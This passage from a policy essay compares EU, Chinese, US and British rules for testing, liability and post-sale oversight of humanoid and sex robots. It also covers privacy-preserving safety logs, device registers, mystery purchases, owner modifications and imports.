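| Check before sale | The maker's own, except for some learning safety systems | The maker's own, against a planned mandatory standard | None specific to home robots |
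| Conduct covered | Force, stopping and tampering; other laws cover data | Intimate touch, dependence and data | Mainly disclosure, suicide risk and minors, in some states |
| After sale | Market surveillance, customs and courts | Regulators | Federal agencies, state authorities and private lawsuits |

China's planned standard for the ethics of humanoid robots would cover several rules that the European route leaves out, but nobody can enforce those rules until someone writes tests for them. "Excessive emotional companionship", for example, has no unit of measurement. The ministry seems aware of this. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline under which China would write those standards by 2028, including some on test methods.

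A mandatory standard does not by itself require a laboratory to test a product before it is sold. China requires certification before sale only for products on a separate official list, and a regulator would have to add humanoids to it. Under the July measures on companion services, regulators instead hold the service provider responsible for what it does. Latham & Watkins lists the market regulator and the Ministry of Public Security among the five agencies that issued the measures. A talking robot needs inspection both as a product and as an online service, and the measures bring together officials who do each.

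The United States relies more on action after harm. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees most household goods, but Ingold notes that it designed its framework for products that stay the same after they leave the factory, and that it has no mandatory standard for AI-enabled consumer robots. Companies must still promptly tell the CPSC about defects that could cause serious injury. The FTC can pursue a maker that breaks a privacy promise. State laws on companion chatbots add other duties. A December 2025 executive order proposed overriding state AI laws that conflict with national policy, but Freshfields' *Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026) reported in July that nothing had yet overridden them.

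Private lawsuits fill part of the gap. California's companion chatbot law allows damages of at least $1,000 per violation, and Illinois's biometric privacy law allows $1,000 to $5,000 when a company collects a voiceprint or face scan without written consent. A court can also make a company hand over internal documents, which a laboratory cannot do. But someone has to sue and tell a court about their sex life. The two We-Vibe customers were able to sue under their initials, and a statute should guarantee any owner of a sex robot the same right.

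Ingold suggests linking the two systems through liability. A maker that had complied with a recognised safety framework would pay for an injury only if it had been negligent, while a maker that had not complied would pay even if it was not at fault. This would give companies a financial reason to pay for testing, but only once someone has defined what compliance means for each kind of robot.

European courts are about to gain a similar tool. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. If a company withholds relevant evidence, a court can presume that its product was defective, so an injured owner would no longer depend on the maker's willingness to share its records.

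Britain has neither a European-style procedure for AI nor a Chinese-style standard. According to Freshfields, the obligations are spread across product safety, data protection and other laws, with no single checklist.

### Checking a robot in a private home

The most direct way to check whether a robot follows the rules at home would be to record what it does, but the recordings would contain intimate data. The European Union's Machinery Regulation will soon require some recording, including a log of software interventions and safety software versions that must be kept for five years. Machines with self-evolving behaviour will also have to record their safety-related decisions and keep each record for a year. These records may be used only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

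A sex robot's record of safety decisions contains far more private information than a list of software versions. An entry such as "23:14, stop command, released in 0.8 seconds" shows when the owner had sex and that someone wanted it to stop. The rule that only national authorities may see the record gives some protection, but it would not stop a thief, and a divorce lawyer might challenge it.

Recording less would solve most of the problem. The robot could log only breaches of its limits, such as a late release or too much pressure, with the month instead of the exact time. A robot that kept within its limits would then have an empty log, but so would one with a broken recorder. The robot could therefore test its recorder at a fixed hour every day, whether or not anyone had used the robot, and log the result. Each entry could contain a code that a protected chip calculates from the previous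 entry, so that deleting one would break the sequence. It is uncertain whether such a short log would satisfy the Regulation, and the Commission should state in its guide that it does.

Several other sources of evidence are available, and they reveal different things.

Owners could download their robot's log by cable and send it to a laboratory of their choice. This keeps them in control of the data, and after an injury the log may be their best evidence. But volunteered logs are a poor measure of how robots behave in general. The owners who volunteer will mostly be angry or enthusiastic, and those who have altered their robots will not volunteer.

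China's planned standard would give every humanoid robot a unique device code. *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026) reports that a standards committee under the industry ministry led the creation of a platform, opened in June, that can assign each humanoid an identity from development to recycling. An owner or second-hand buyer can use the code to find out whether a recall affects a robot and which software it should have. It doesn't show what the robot does. The register of codes should identify only machines, because adding buyers' names would make it a list of people who own sex robots. A maker can still announce a recall by publishing the codes of the affected robots.

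Ingold cites two American models for incident reporting. Employers must report a death at work within eight hours, and a pending regime would give companies 72 hours to report significant cyber incidents. Such reports reveal dangers that laboratories did not anticipate, but they will undercount injuries that embarrass the owner. Hospitals can help without naming anyone, because emergency departments already record which product caused an injury. The European Commission must consider the EU's injury database, among other sources, when it decides which machines need outside assessment. Calculating an injury rate also requires knowing how many robots people use, which is another reason to publish sales figures.

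**Mystery purchases.** EU market surveillance authorities may buy products under a cover identity and take them apart. This is the best check on whether the robots in the shops match the one that passed the test, and it requires nothing from owners. But ten of RealDoll's new robots would cost more than $200,000, and by the formula for clean trials, even if none of the ten had a hardware fault, about a quarter of all units could still have one. For software, one robot is usually enough, because every unit runs the same version. An authority could therefore buy one or two new robots and spend the rest of its budget on used ones, to see how updates and wear have changed them.

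Together, these methods make it possible to inspect the product without monitoring its owner, so some violations will go undetected. An owner who bypasses his robot's refusal while alone at home will almost never be caught, but the cameras needed to catch him would do more harm than the violation.

### Modified robots, replaced models and imports

Owners will modify their robots. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, except a private person who does so for his own use. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing one enough to require new protective measures. Removing a robot's refusals creates no mechanical hazard, so a shop that sold sex robots modified in this way would probably not take on the manufacturer's duties. A law on refusal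 should make such a shop responsible for the robots it sells.

The definition also affects Somnia's wireless updates. Because these are planned changes, the Regulation would not treat the new positions as substantial modifications, and Somnia would have to consider them in its original risk assessment. An inspector should ask to see that assessment before the first update, because a company cannot assess the risk of a position it has not yet designed.

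Makers can limit the damage from tampering by using a small controller with its own locked software to enforce the force limits and the stop command, and running the conversation elsewhere. An owner who installed another language model would lose the refusals but keep the protection against crushing. This separation also suits the earlier proposal that a failed company's software should go to its customers. The independent party could release the conversation software freely and the motor software only to qualified repairers.

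When a robot's language model is replaced, the robot itself may hold no record of the change. The Regulation requires a machine to identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, and to collect evidence of changes. But a language model on a remote server is not installed on the robot, and a chatbot is not obviously necessary for safe operation. A rule for AI dolls should therefore require the maker to display the name and version of the model in use and to publish the dates on which it changed, so that a laboratory can tell at once whether its results still apply.

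Imported robots pose another difficulty because the manufacturer may be out of regulators' reach. The Regulation requires an importer to confirm that the manufacturer has carried out the assessment, put its own name and address on the product or its papers, and keep the documents for ten years. Where the risks justify it, the importer must also test samples. An importer that sells the robot under its own brand takes on all the manufacturer's duties. These duties are easy to enforce against a dealer with a showroom but much harder to enforce against a seller who posts single dolls from abroad. EU law requires such sellers to have a responsible company in the EU, but a customs officer with thousands of parcels can check only a few.

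Customs officers can check for a CE mark, an importer's name and a clearly adult body, but they cannot find out whether the robot pleads. Marketplaces are better placed to check for a test certificate, because they can block a listing before anyone pays. Vietnam already requires providers to register conformity results for high-risk AI systems in a national database, according to Freshfields. A public register for robots would let a marketplace match a listing's device code and software version to a laboratory's report. It would also have to record withdrawn certificates, or a seller could keep using one that a software update had made obsolete.
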